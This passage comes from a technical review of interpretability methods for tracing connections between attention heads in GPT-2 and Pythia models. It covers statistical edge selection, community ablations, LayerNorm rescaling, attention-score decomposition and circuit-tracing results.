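| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In a randomly initialized model, only 2–3% of pairs fall on either side, so training must produce the rest. Much of this is separation, since in the value channel most source heads write in directions that a given later head reads less than chance would predict. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that value connections mattered little in small models, but Wang doesn't explain why training pushes these subspaces apart.

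Averages over layers can hide important pairs. In GPT-2 small, the heads in layers 7 to 11 mostly read little of what the others write, yet the S-inhibition heads and the name movers they steer are all in those layers.

### Choosing the exceptional pairs

Averaged over the three channels, 47% of the head pairs in GPT-2 small are above chance. A graph with an edge for each of these pairs would connect almost all the heads, so Wang uses a second baseline to select only the pairs that stand out among trained pairs of the same kind.

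1. He groups the candidates by channel and by the number of layers between source and target. GPT-2 small has three channels and eleven possible distances, which makes 33 groups.
2. In each group he takes the median composition score and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation.
3. A pair's new z-score is its composition score minus the group median, divided by that spread.
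4. He converts the z-score into a p-value, the share of a normal distribution that lies above it.
5. Within each channel he applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the cut-off so that an expected 5% or fewer of the selected edges are false.

As an example of the fifth step, each channel in GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs. A normal distribution has 0.135% of its mass above z = 3, so about 13 ordinary pairs should pass that cut-off by chance. If 300 pairs pass, roughly 4% of them are false and the cut-off is acceptable. If only 100 pass, an estimated 13% are false and the cut-off has to rise. The final cut-offs for this model are between 2.8 and 3.2.

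The median and MAD limit how much the exceptional pairs distort the baseline used to detect them. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, the estimated spread grew by up to five times and 61% of the edges disappeared. Another robust estimate of the spread, based on the interquartile range, gave almost the same graph.

The 5% rate assumes that the scores of ordinary pairs follow a roughly normal distribution and that exceptional pairs are rare. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that rate under every kind of dependence between tests, and pairs that share a head are not independent. A "false" edge is an ordinary trained pair whose score is high by chance, and a connection that the model relies on can miss the cut-off if its overlap is typical for its kind.

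An edge also shows only that a connection is possible, not that the model uses it. Wang's closest evidence of use comes from neurons. On ordinary text, the activations of neuron pairs with closely aligned write and read directions (an absolute cosine of at least 0.5) have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. He made no such measurement for heads.

### The resulting graph of GPT-2 small

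The procedure selects 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, and these link 717 pairs of heads. For 326 of those pairs, it selects more than one channel. Heads in layers 0 and 1 mostly broadcast, with edges to many later heads, while heads in the middle and late layers mostly receive. L4H11 ranks first among the key-channel sources for each of the five main induction heads.

Many edges skip several layers, with a median distance of five compared with four for all eligible pairs. About 6% of pairs one to five layers apart are linked, compared with 11% to 14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. Because each distance has its own baseline, this means that exceptional scores are more common among distant pairs, not that distant heads overlap more in absolute terms. Distant pairs also have to start in the earliest layers, where the broadcasting heads are, so the effect of distance is hard to separate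 from the effect of layer.

Wang then divided the graph into communities, groups of heads with more links among themselves than expected from each head's number of links. He used the Louvain algorithm, which moves heads between groups until no move improves the division. This produced five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. The boundaries shift somewhat from run to run, but all five induction heads landed in the same community in all ten runs, together with the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. Five heads assigned at random to communities of these sizes would all end up together only about twice in a thousand tries.

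### Why the same score looked like noise before

In the earlier tests on GPT-2 small, the composition score barely separated known heads and connections from random ones, but Wang used it to recover the induction connections. These results are compatible for three reasons.

First, the comparisons differ. Merullo and colleagues compared known pairs with pairs that included a random head from the same trained model. Most of those pairs are already far from chance, so known pairs are much harder to distinguish from them than from random rotations.

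Calibration also helps, because a gap of 0.007 between raw scores can be many standard deviations for one pair and still be small compared with the differences between layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues found, for example, that the size of the OV matrices grows with depth in GPT-2 small, and that value-channel scores tend to fall as the matrices involved get larger. Wang's groups remove only the part of this variation that depends on distance.

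The most important reason is probably the number of dimensions each connection uses. The link from L4H11 to the induction heads uses many, so a score that sums over all dimensions should detect it. An S-inhibition head's signal to the name movers uses too few dimensions for such a score to detect reliably. Induction was therefore a favourable test, and Wang reports no comparable test of the links from S-inhibition heads to name movers.

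### When coupling appears in training

The Pythia models come with public checkpoints, which let Wang repeat the comparison with chance at different points in training. These are the percentages of pairs above and below chance in Pythia-160m:

| Training step | Key: above / below | Query: above / below | Value: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
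| 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| 16,000 | 58 / 22 | 71 / 15 | 25 / 56 |
| 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |

Coupling appears within the first thousand training steps, and most avoidance comes later. In Pythia-2.8B, the value channel reverses. At step 1,000, 56% of value pairs are above chance and none are below, but in the final model 27% are above and 50% are below. Wang found that the public files for steps 0 and 16,000 of Pythia-2.8B contain the final weights, so it helps to compare the checkpoints before repeating this analysis.

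These percentages describe the whole population of heads. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) follows particular heads in a two-layer attention-only model with about three million parameters. It divides training into stages using an estimate of how freely the weights can vary without changing the loss.

Between steps 900 and 6,500, the model learned common short phrases, and the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from a shared subspace. The previous-token heads' attention patterns developed mainly between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and the induction heads' patterns from step 8,500.

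Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit form before attention patterns or outputs measurably change. This order is clearer for the induction heads than for the previous-token heads, because some first-layer heads already attended slightly more to the previous token during the earlier stage. In Song and colleagues' artificial copying task, however, matching subspaces and better copying appeared together. If heads can become coupled before their behavior changes, a high score in a partly trained model may belong to a connection that has no effect yet.

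### Removing a whole community

To test whether the communities correspond to anything the model does, Wang disabled the 30-head community that contains the induction heads. He gave GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict only the second block, by copying from the first. Its average loss is 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The difference, 12.40 nats, is the induction gain.

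He ablated each head by replacing its attention-weighted average of values with the mean over a set of reference prompts. The head then writes the same vector at every position, regardless of the text. For comparison, he ablated five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads ablated | Number | Induction gain lost | Median for random sets | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
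| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 nats |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 nats |
| Other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 nats |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 nats |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 nats |

Removing any group that includes the five induction heads would do considerable damage, so the row with the other 25 heads is the more demanding test. Removing those 25 eliminates more of the gain than removing the induction heads does. It also eliminates far more than one would expect from the effects of removing L4H11 and the other 24 separately, which suggests that these heads can replace one another.

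The result supports the group as a whole, but not the individual edges in it. L4H11 has the strongest key-channel edge into every induction head, yet removing it reduces the model's gain by only 1.9%. The induction heads may normally use L4H11, but the edge score did not predict how much removing it would matter.

Ablating a head also removes its influence on everything, including MLPs, the output, and later heads it has no edge to. Any graph that put the same 30 heads in one community would also pass the test, however it connected them. Isolating the effect of one edge requires path patching.

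Wang also chose this community because he already knew it contained the induction heads. His controls were random heads, so the experiment does not show that the map finds the community's other 25 heads better than a simpler method, such as looking for heads that attend to the previous token.

He repeated the test on five other models. The last column uses random heads from outside the community, without matching their layers.

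| Model | Community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random, matched by layer | Random, from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 heads | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
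| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(The layer-matched figure for GPT-2 small differs from the 1.9% above because Wang drew new random sets.)

GPT-2 medium is the only clean replication. In GPT-2 large, the community is a quarter of all heads, and removing it raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads does nearly as much damage as removing the community, so the test is uninformative. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes more than half the heads in 17 layers. This leaves too few other heads for a proper layer-matched control, so half of the control's heads belong to the community itself. Losses above 100% mean that the model predicts the copy worse than the original block.

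An experiment on neurons comes closer to testing the scores. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by their combined coupling into the five induction heads and ablated the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons. The induction gain fell by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Ablating only the top 100 reduced the gain by less than 1%. The ranking therefore helps identify which neurons matter, but their influence is spread across many of them.

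### Deleting two shared directions

If many heads use the same few directions, those directions raise the scores of many pairs. Wang looked for such shared directions by pooling the weights of the whole model.

1. For a given direction in the stream, he calculated what share of each head's query, key, value and output weights lies along it, and added up the shares over all heads and the embedding and unembedding matrices. He kept the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals.
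2. From those ten, he took the two that overlap most with the model's position information relative to its token embeddings, because induction depends on position.
3. He removed both directions from the residual stream at the input of every layer and before the output.

Each cell below gives the share of induction gain lost, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats. The last two columns show the effect of deleting the two main directions of variation in the activations and in the position information.

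| Model | Wang's two directions | Main activation directions | Main position directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 31.3% / 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 2.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 2.0% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 32.1% / 4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 87.9% / 6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 68.1% / 9.3 |

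In these models, deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the gain and at most 0.2 nats. Wang left out GPT-Neo because random deletions alone removed 60–98% of its gain.

In GPT-2 small, the effect is fairly specific to copying. The loss on the first random block hardly changes, from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, but the loss on the repeated block rises from 0.25 to 11.89. The loss on ordinary text also rises by 1.6 nats, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to about a fifth of its former value.

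The Pythia results are much harder to interpret. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of about 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats leaves these models almost unable to predict text. The deleted directions are necessary for induction and apparently also for nearly everything else the models do.

The Pythia directions also do not come from the weights alone. These models use rotary position embeddings and have no matrix of position vectors, so Wang estimated the position information from activations on random tokens.

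A shared direction complicates tracing one head's influence. If dozens of heads write along it and dozens read it, all those pairs get higher scores, and the scores don't show which source a target depends on.

### Hub heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for heads that connect to many others, using the Projection Kernel. For each source head, they found the later head with the highest kernel and credited the value to that target. A head's inlet score is the total it receives in this way. The outlet score works in reverse: each target credits the earlier head with which it has the highest kernel. The leading heads in GPT-2 small are:

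| Channel | Highest inlet scores | Highest outlet scores |
|---|---|---|
| Query | L10H7 (161), L5H6 (135), L7H1 (100) | L7H6 (243), L1H1 (178), L4H7 (129) |
| Key | L5H1 (141), L7H7 (123), L5H5 (105) | L4H7 (264), L4H11 (192), L0H9 (143) |
| Value | L4H7 (228), L11H3 (181), L9H3 (146) | L0H1 (202), L3H0 (92), L4H7 (79) |

The key channel again reflects the induction circuit, with L4H11 among the top outlets and the induction heads L5H1 and L5H5 among the top inlets. But only a source's best match gets credit, so if two targets match it almost equally well, one gets full credit and the other gets none. The scores also don't correct for layer position, even though a head in layer 1 can receive credit from only 12 sources.

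L4H7 has the highest value inlet score and is among the top three outlets in every channel. Yamagiwa and colleagues classify it as an identity head, one that attends mostly to its own position. The label fits only loosely, because on repeated random tokens L4H7 gives its own position 36% of its attention on average, compared with 97% for L0H3, the clearest example. In BLOOM-560M, two identity heads, L5H2 and L6H3, also have high inlet and outlet scores.

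From the scores, L4H7 appears to collect what earlier heads have written and pass it on. But when a head attends to its own position, everything it reads is already in the stream there, and stays there for later heads to read directly. L4H7 could still be useful if it took information from directions that later heads don't read and wrote it to directions they do. Yamagiwa and colleagues themselves question whether L4H7 adds anything to what the stream already carries, and they leave the question open.

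## Measuring one head's contribution to a later head on a given prompt

Weights show which connections are possible. A researcher can measure how much a source head contributes to a target head on an actual prompt by running the model once, storing its activations and multiplying a few of them by the target's weights. The result is exactly what the source supplied on that forward pass, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without the source.

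### The size of a write

The source head writes the vector $w_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ at position $i$. Each term in the sum comes from one token, so $w_i$ can also be split by token. A head can put most of its attention on one token and still write very little if that token's value vector is small.

We can reduce this vector to one number in several ways, and they can give different results. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and contains only the writes of two heads, (5, −2) from head A and (1, 4) from head B. Their total is (6, 2).

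The simplest measure is the norm, or length, of the vector a head adds to the residual stream. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) used norms to compare what an attention block mixes in from other tokens with what it preserves of a token's own vector. In the models it covers, which fill in missing words, the mixed-in part was well under half of the total.

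ALTI compares each contribution with the total it belongs to. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced it to estimate how much each input token contributes to a prediction, and *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applied it to translation models. It uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors' coordinates. The proximity of a write $w$ to the stream $x$ is

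$$\mathrm{proximity}(w, x) = \max\left(\lVert x \rVert_1 - \lVert w - x \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Dividing by the total proximity of all components gives each one's share. In the example, A's proximity is 8 − 5 = 3 and B's is 8 − 7 = 1.

The third option is to project the write onto an output direction, usually the difference between the unembedding vectors of two possible answers, such as "Mary" and "John". In this example, that direction is (0, 1).

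| Measure | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| ALTI share | 75% | 25% |
| Projection on (0, 1) | −2 | 4 |

ALTI scores A higher because A is more similar to the total, while the projection scores B higher because B pushes toward the answer. ALTI also gives zero to any write that on balance points against the stream, regardless of its size or how later heads use it.

None of these numbers depends on a target head. A target that reads only the first coordinate receives 5 from A and 1 from B, and a target that reads only the second receives −2 from A and 4 from B.

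Some published influence scores rank heads by their effect on the output rather than on later heads. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) define such a score for a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injections (inputs that try to override a language model's instructions). They multiply three numbers: the projection of a head's write on the direction that separates "injection" from "benign", the head's ALTI share within its layer, and the layer's weight among all layers.

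The highest-scoring heads are mostly in the last two layers, as one would expect for direct effects on the output. On the IOI task, a score like this could easily miss L4H11, because that head writes its useful output at "went", but the model predicts at the final "to".

The evidence is mixed even on whether the combined score predicts a head's effect on the output. Bouger and colleagues ranked heads separately on correctly detected attacks and on correctly passed benign prompts, and ablated the top six each time. When they ranked heads on attacks, ablating the top six by combined score made the classifier miss 257 more of about 10,000 attacks, compared with 161 for the projection alone and 117 for the ALTI share alone. When they ranked heads on benign prompts, ablating the top six by projection alone did the most overall damage. They report no comparison with random heads.

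### From the stream to the target's input

To measure influence on a target, one has to follow the write into it. The target does not read the raw write, because LayerNorm comes first. With LayerNorm's learned scale folded into the target's weights, the source's part of the target's input is

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i - \bar{w}_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\bar{w}_i$ is the average of the write's own coordinates and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the *whole* stream at that position, as the target's layer computed it on this forward pass. If every upstream component gets the same treatment, the pieces add up to exactly what the target reads, apart from a constant bias.

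The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) saves LayerNorm's scale factor from the forward pass and divides every component by it. Applying LayerNorm to each write separately would give a negligible write the same length as a dominant one, and the results would no longer sum to the normalized residual stream.

Multiplying $\hat{w}_i$ by the target's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ then gives the source's contribution, a vector of 64 numbers, to the target's query, key or value at that position.

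The division by $\sigma_i$ can change the strength of a write considerably. If $\sigma_i$ is 10 where a layer-5 head reads the stream and 25 where a layer-11 head reads it, the same layer-4 write reaches the layer-11 head at 40% of the strength at which it reaches the layer-5 head. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 medium, the stream vector at the first token is often close to ten times as long as at other tokens. A write at the first token therefore arrives at roughly a tenth of the strength it would have elsewhere.

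### The error from a fixed factor

The rescaled write describes a single forward pass exactly. Using it to predict the effect of removing the source introduces an error, because removal also changes $\sigma_i$.

Take any quantity that the target reads linearly. Before the division, let the source contribute $a$ to it and the rest of the stream $b$. If removing the source changes the factor from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the quantity falls by

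$$\frac{a+b}{\sigma} - \frac{b}{\sigma'} = \frac{a}{\sigma} + b\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right).$$

The fixed-factor estimate is $a/\sigma$, and the last term is its error. Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 20$, and the factor falls from 10 to 9.9. The estimate is 0.10 but the true change is 0.08, so a 1% change in the factor makes the estimate 25% too high. The error is worst when a small source contributes to something that the rest of the stream also contributes to heavily.

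Baroni and colleagues measured this error for each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the fixed-factor estimate was off by 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). This figure applies to the final normalization and the logits. The error for a target head could be larger or smaller, depending on how much the rest of the stream contributes to its queries and keys.

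Skipping normalization may distort the sizes of contributions more than their ranking. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), projections that skipped normalization gave similar results to direct effects from path patching for how neurons affect the logits, differing mainly in magnitude.

How an error in the factor affects attention scores depends on the position where it occurs. Apart from bias terms, the factor at the target's own position multiplies its whole row of scores, so an error there makes the predicted attention pattern too sharp or too flat but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. The factors at the attended positions differ from token to token, so errors in them can change the ranking.

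Some researchers go further and replace the factor with one constant for all prompts. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the factor varies little between forward passes, except at first tokens and end-of-text markers. Even so, replacing it in every layer of GPT-2 at once broke the model beyond repair, while replacing it gradually across the layers, with fine-tuning in between, worked.

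Baroni and colleagues extended that procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2. The resulting models have no fixed-factor error, and their loss on text similar to their training data is only 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best comparison model's. A researcher could use these models to check a result, although fine-tuning may have changed some connections between heads.

### Splitting an attention score

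The four-term split of the attention score also holds for rescaled vectors. If $\hat{r}_i$ is everything in the target's input at position $i$ except the source's part, including biases, then

$$8\, s_{ij} = (\hat{r}_i + \hat{w}_i)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, (\hat{r}_j + \hat{w}_j).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same four terms as before. We can see how they combine in a simplified example where the query and key are single numbers. The rest of the stream contributes 3 to the query and 2 to the key, and the source contributes 1 to the query and 4 to the key.

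| | Rest of the key (2) | Source's part of the key (4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the query (3)** | 6 | 12 |
| **Source's part of the query (1)** | 2 | 4 |

The product is 4 × 6 = 24. Removing the source from the key alone lowers the product by 16, and removing it from the query alone lowers the product by 6. Removing it from both lowers the product by 18 rather than 22, because the "both at once" term of 4 is included in each of the first two reductions.

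*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) reports the query and key sides separately. It multiplies the target's whole query by the source's part of the key, and the source's part of the query by the whole key. In the example, these products are 16 and 6. Each is a correct share of the score, and on either side the shares of all upstream components add up to the total. However, adding a source's two shares counts the "both at once" term twice.

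This term looks fairly weak in the weights of GPT-2 small. Wang calculated its normalized strength for all 9,504 head pairs, and it never exceeded 0.35 times the smaller of the pair's key and query scores.

The same multiplication works for all components at once. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small reads the outputs of 108 heads and nine MLPs, two embeddings and a bias, so its score for one pair of tokens is a sum of 120 × 120 = 14,400 terms. This split by component is the basis for tracing connections automatically, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also builds on it.

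### Competition between tokens

A contribution to one token's score matters only relative to the scores of the other tokens. Suppose the target can attend to three tokens with equal scores, so each gets an attention weight of 0.33. Adding 2 to every score changes nothing, as before, but if a source adds 2 to only the first, that token's weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 1 + 1} \approx 0.79$$

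and the other two fall to about 0.11 each.

Adding 2 to one token's score multiplies that token's odds (its weight divided by the weight of all the others together) by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The change in its weight depends on the starting value. If the first token starts 4 points behind the other two, the same contribution raises its weight only from 0.01 to 0.06. If it starts 6 points ahead, its weight goes from 0.995 to 0.999.

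A source head can also increase attention to a token without changing that token's score. An S-inhibition head can make a name mover attend more to "Mary" just by lowering the score of "John". Someone who measured only the source head's contribution to the score of "Mary" would miss this effect.

In the query channel, a single write by the earlier head changes the later head's attention scores for all the tokens that head can attend to. This shifts attention only to the extent that the change in score differs from key to key.

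To measure the effect on the pattern, one can subtract the source's contributions from the row of scores, apply the softmax again and compare the two patterns. For small contributions there is a shortcut. If the source adds $\delta_j$ to the score of token $j$, that token's weight changes by approximately

$$A_{ij}\left(\delta_j - \sum_k A_{ik}\,\delta_k\right).$$

The sum is the average of the source's contributions, weighted by the target's attention. In the three-token example, the formula predicts a rise of 0.44, close to the actual rise of 0.45, even though a contribution of 2 is not especially small.

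Chen and colleagues score each source and target more simply, by the standard deviation across tokens of the source's key-side contributions. If the source adds 2 to every token, the score is 0, and if it adds 2 to one of three tokens, the score is 0.94. But the standard deviation ignores how much attention each token gets. A source scores 0.94 even if the one token it adds to has an attention score so far below the others that adding 2 makes no practical difference.

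The scores were tested in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each component's scores with all later heads were added up over 1,000 sentences. The component's output was then subtracted from the input of all later attention layers to measure how much worse the model predicted held-out text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between the summed score and this worsening averaged between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the model.

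This is good evidence that the totals reflect each source's overall influence. It is weaker evidence about single pairs, because a source's total could be right even if its influence were assigned to the wrong targets. Chen and colleagues also tested only five components per layer, which they chose to cover the range of scores, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

### The value channel

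Once the target head's attention pattern is fixed, its attention weights determine how much of each of the source head's writes it moves through the value channel, and softmax competition has no further effect. If the source writes equally strong vectors at two positions, and the target attends to those positions with weights of 0.90 and 0.05, the first write contributes 18 times as much as the second.

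In the IOI circuit, if the duplicate-token heads wrote the same vector at "store" instead of at the second "John", the S-inhibition heads would move little of it, even if the two sets of heads had closely matched weights.

The source's contribution is again a vector, so we again need a way to measure its size. Chen and colleagues take the dot product of the source's part of the target's value at position $j$ with the whole value, $(W_V \hat{w}_j) \cdot v_j$. These dot products add up to the squared length of the value, so each source's share is easy to read. A source's share can be negative if it opposes what the rest of the stream contributes.

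There is no natural way to convert a contribution of 2 to an attention score into an equivalent contribution to a value, so combining the channels requires choosing weights. Chen and colleagues simply give each channel a weight of one third.

### Comparing two prompts

A contribution can be large but unrelated to the task. Chen and colleagues found that components in layer 0 got nearly as much credit on control prompts, in which no name repeats, as on IOI prompts. Comparing contributions on two prompts removes whatever is the same on both.

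Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, base an edge score on this idea. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and take the difference between each component's outputs. They also run the model on each answer alone, "Paris" and "Rome", because they hypothesize that processing an answer token in isolation reveals the directions the model uses to produce it.

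For the key channel, the share of a source $a$ in the input of a target $b$ is

$$R^{K}_{a \to b} = \frac{(W_K\, \Delta o_a) \cdot \Delta k_b}{(W_K\, \Delta x_b) \cdot \Delta k_b}$$

where $\Delta o_a$ is the difference in the source's output, $\Delta x_b$ is the difference in the whole stream entering the target's layer, and $\Delta k_b$ is a difference between two of the target's keys. The query and value shares have the same form. Within each channel, the shares of all upstream components add up to 1.

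A component's share of the total can be negative or exceed 100%, because contributions can have opposite signs. If three components contribute 3, 1 and −2 along the chosen direction, the total is 2 and their shares are 150%, 50% and −100%. When large contributions nearly cancel, the total is close to zero and the shares become very large.

The paper is inconsistent about whether $\Delta k_b$ comes from the prompts or from the isolated answer tokens. If it comes from the prompts, the score is the source's share of the actual change in the target's key. If it comes from the answer tokens, the score also relies on the hypothesis that isolated tokens give the right direction.

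### Weighting the channels

Saurez and colleagues weight the three channels using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

1. They run the target head with each of its query, key and value inputs taken either from the normal prompt or from the contrasting one, which gives eight combinations.
2. For each combination they measure how far the head's output points along the answer direction.
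3. A channel's Shapley value is the average change from switching it to the normal prompt, over all orders in which one could switch the three channels.

If $S_{QK}$ is the result with only the query and key from the normal prompt, and $S_{\emptyset}$ the result with none, the query's value is

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}(S_Q - S_{\emptyset}) + \tfrac{1}{6}(S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac{1}{6}(S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac{1}{3}(S_{QKV} - S_{KV}).$$

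Suppose the result is 6 when both the query and the value come from the normal prompt, and 0 otherwise, regardless of the key. The formula gives the query and the value 3 each and the key 0. If we had instead started with all three channels from the contrasting prompt and switched only one at a time to the normal prompt, each channel would have received 0.

The edge score multiplies each share by its channel's weight, adds the three products, and multiplies the sum by the target's importance for the answer. The weights have to be the Shapley values divided by their total, because otherwise the target's importance would count twice.

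On GPT-2 small, these weights agree only partly with Wang and colleagues' path-patching results. The name movers depend mostly on their queries, as expected. But the S-inhibition heads appear to depend mostly on their keys, whereas Wang and colleagues found that duplicate-token and induction heads influence them through their values. One possible reason is that the Shapley values measure how far a head's output points toward the answer. This is a poor measure of what S-inhibition heads contribute, because they affect the answer mainly by changing the name movers' queries.

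### Benchmark results and simplifications

Saurez and colleagues compared their edge rankings with those from edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, and from EAP-IG, a more careful version. The table gives the circuit–model distance, which measures how far circuits built from each ranking are from matching the full model's performance. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Each cell lists the scores for Circuit Fingerprints, EAP and EAP-IG, in that order.

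| Model | IOI | Subject–verb agreement | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.05 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.05 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.04 |

Circuit Fingerprints does worse than EAP-IG in all eleven comparisons. It does better than plain EAP in one, ties in three and does worse in seven. Most of the gaps are small, which is respectable for a method that needs no gradients. But the benchmark evaluates whole circuits, including MLPs, so it does not show that the method scores any particular pair of heads correctly. Saurez and colleagues also give no result for a random ranking.

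They attribute part of the gap to two simplifications. One is ignoring normalization, so the shares describe the raw residual stream rather than the rescaled input that the target head receives.

The other is that they use only the final token position, which is a more serious limitation for mapping connections between heads. The final position is often the right place to measure an effect on the later head's queries, as with the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers. But keys and values mostly come from earlier positions, such as "went" and the second "John" in the IOI circuit, and the score does not measure what a head writes at those positions.

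## Tracing signals back from head to head in a single forward pass

Splitting a target head's input by component is exact, but it gives a long list of contributors. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write at least something along the directions a given target head reads. Tracing methods keep only the most important contributions. They start at the model's answer, find the components that contributed most to it, then find the components that contributed most to those, and so on back towards the input. This gives a graph of connections for one prompt from a single forward pass.

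*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduced an early tracer of this kind. At each step, the tracer measures contributions by ALTI proximity and drops those below a threshold. Ferrando and Voita argue that this is much faster than patching, needs no contrasting prompts and cannot activate the backup heads that make interventions hard to interpret. But the method takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what a head moved but not why the head attended to that position.

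### Paired directions in the QK matrix

To explain why a target attends from position $i$ to position $j$, Franco and Crovella apply the SVD to the target's QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues had used the SVD on weights alone, but Franco and Crovella combine it with the activations of a particular prompt. Leaving out biases, the attention score becomes a sum of 64 terms:

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8} \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (u_k^{\top} x_i)(v_k^{\top} x_j)$$

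Each query direction $u_k$ is paired with a key direction $v_k$. A term is large only if the residual stream has a large component along $u_k$ at position $i$ and along $v_k$ at position $j$. If a head responds to one particular kind of match, a few terms should make up most of its score.

Franco and Crovella define the noise as the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less, and the signal as the rest. If a small head had the terms 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would add up to −1 and count as noise. The signal would be 10 and 6, which add up to 16, close to the full score of 15.

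They applied the rule wherever a head put more than half its attention on one token. On 256 IOI prompts, the signal usually consisted of 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three. Scores on ordinary text were similarly sparse. The S-inhibition head L8H6 consistently used about six pairs of directions, and L4H11 mainly used one. One pair is apparently enough for L4H11 to attend to the previous position, even though its output to the induction heads spans many dimensions. L3H0 used a broad set, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens to find duplicates.

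Measuring each source's write only along the signal directions makes the S-inhibition heads easier to identify. With all 64 directions, many heads appear to contribute to the name movers L9H9 and L10H0 at the final "to", and the S-inhibition heads do not stand out. With only the signal directions, the S-inhibition head L8H6 stands out for both name movers, and two others, L7H3 and L7H9, also stand out for L9H9.

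Franco and Crovella then traced back from the three name movers. At each step they kept the smallest set of source heads that supplied 70% of the total contribution. The edges that appeared most often connect 21 heads, 11 of which belong to the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so the precision is 0.52. A trace from the name movers could have reached 16 of the circuit's heads, so the recall is 0.69.

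### From a heuristic to a test

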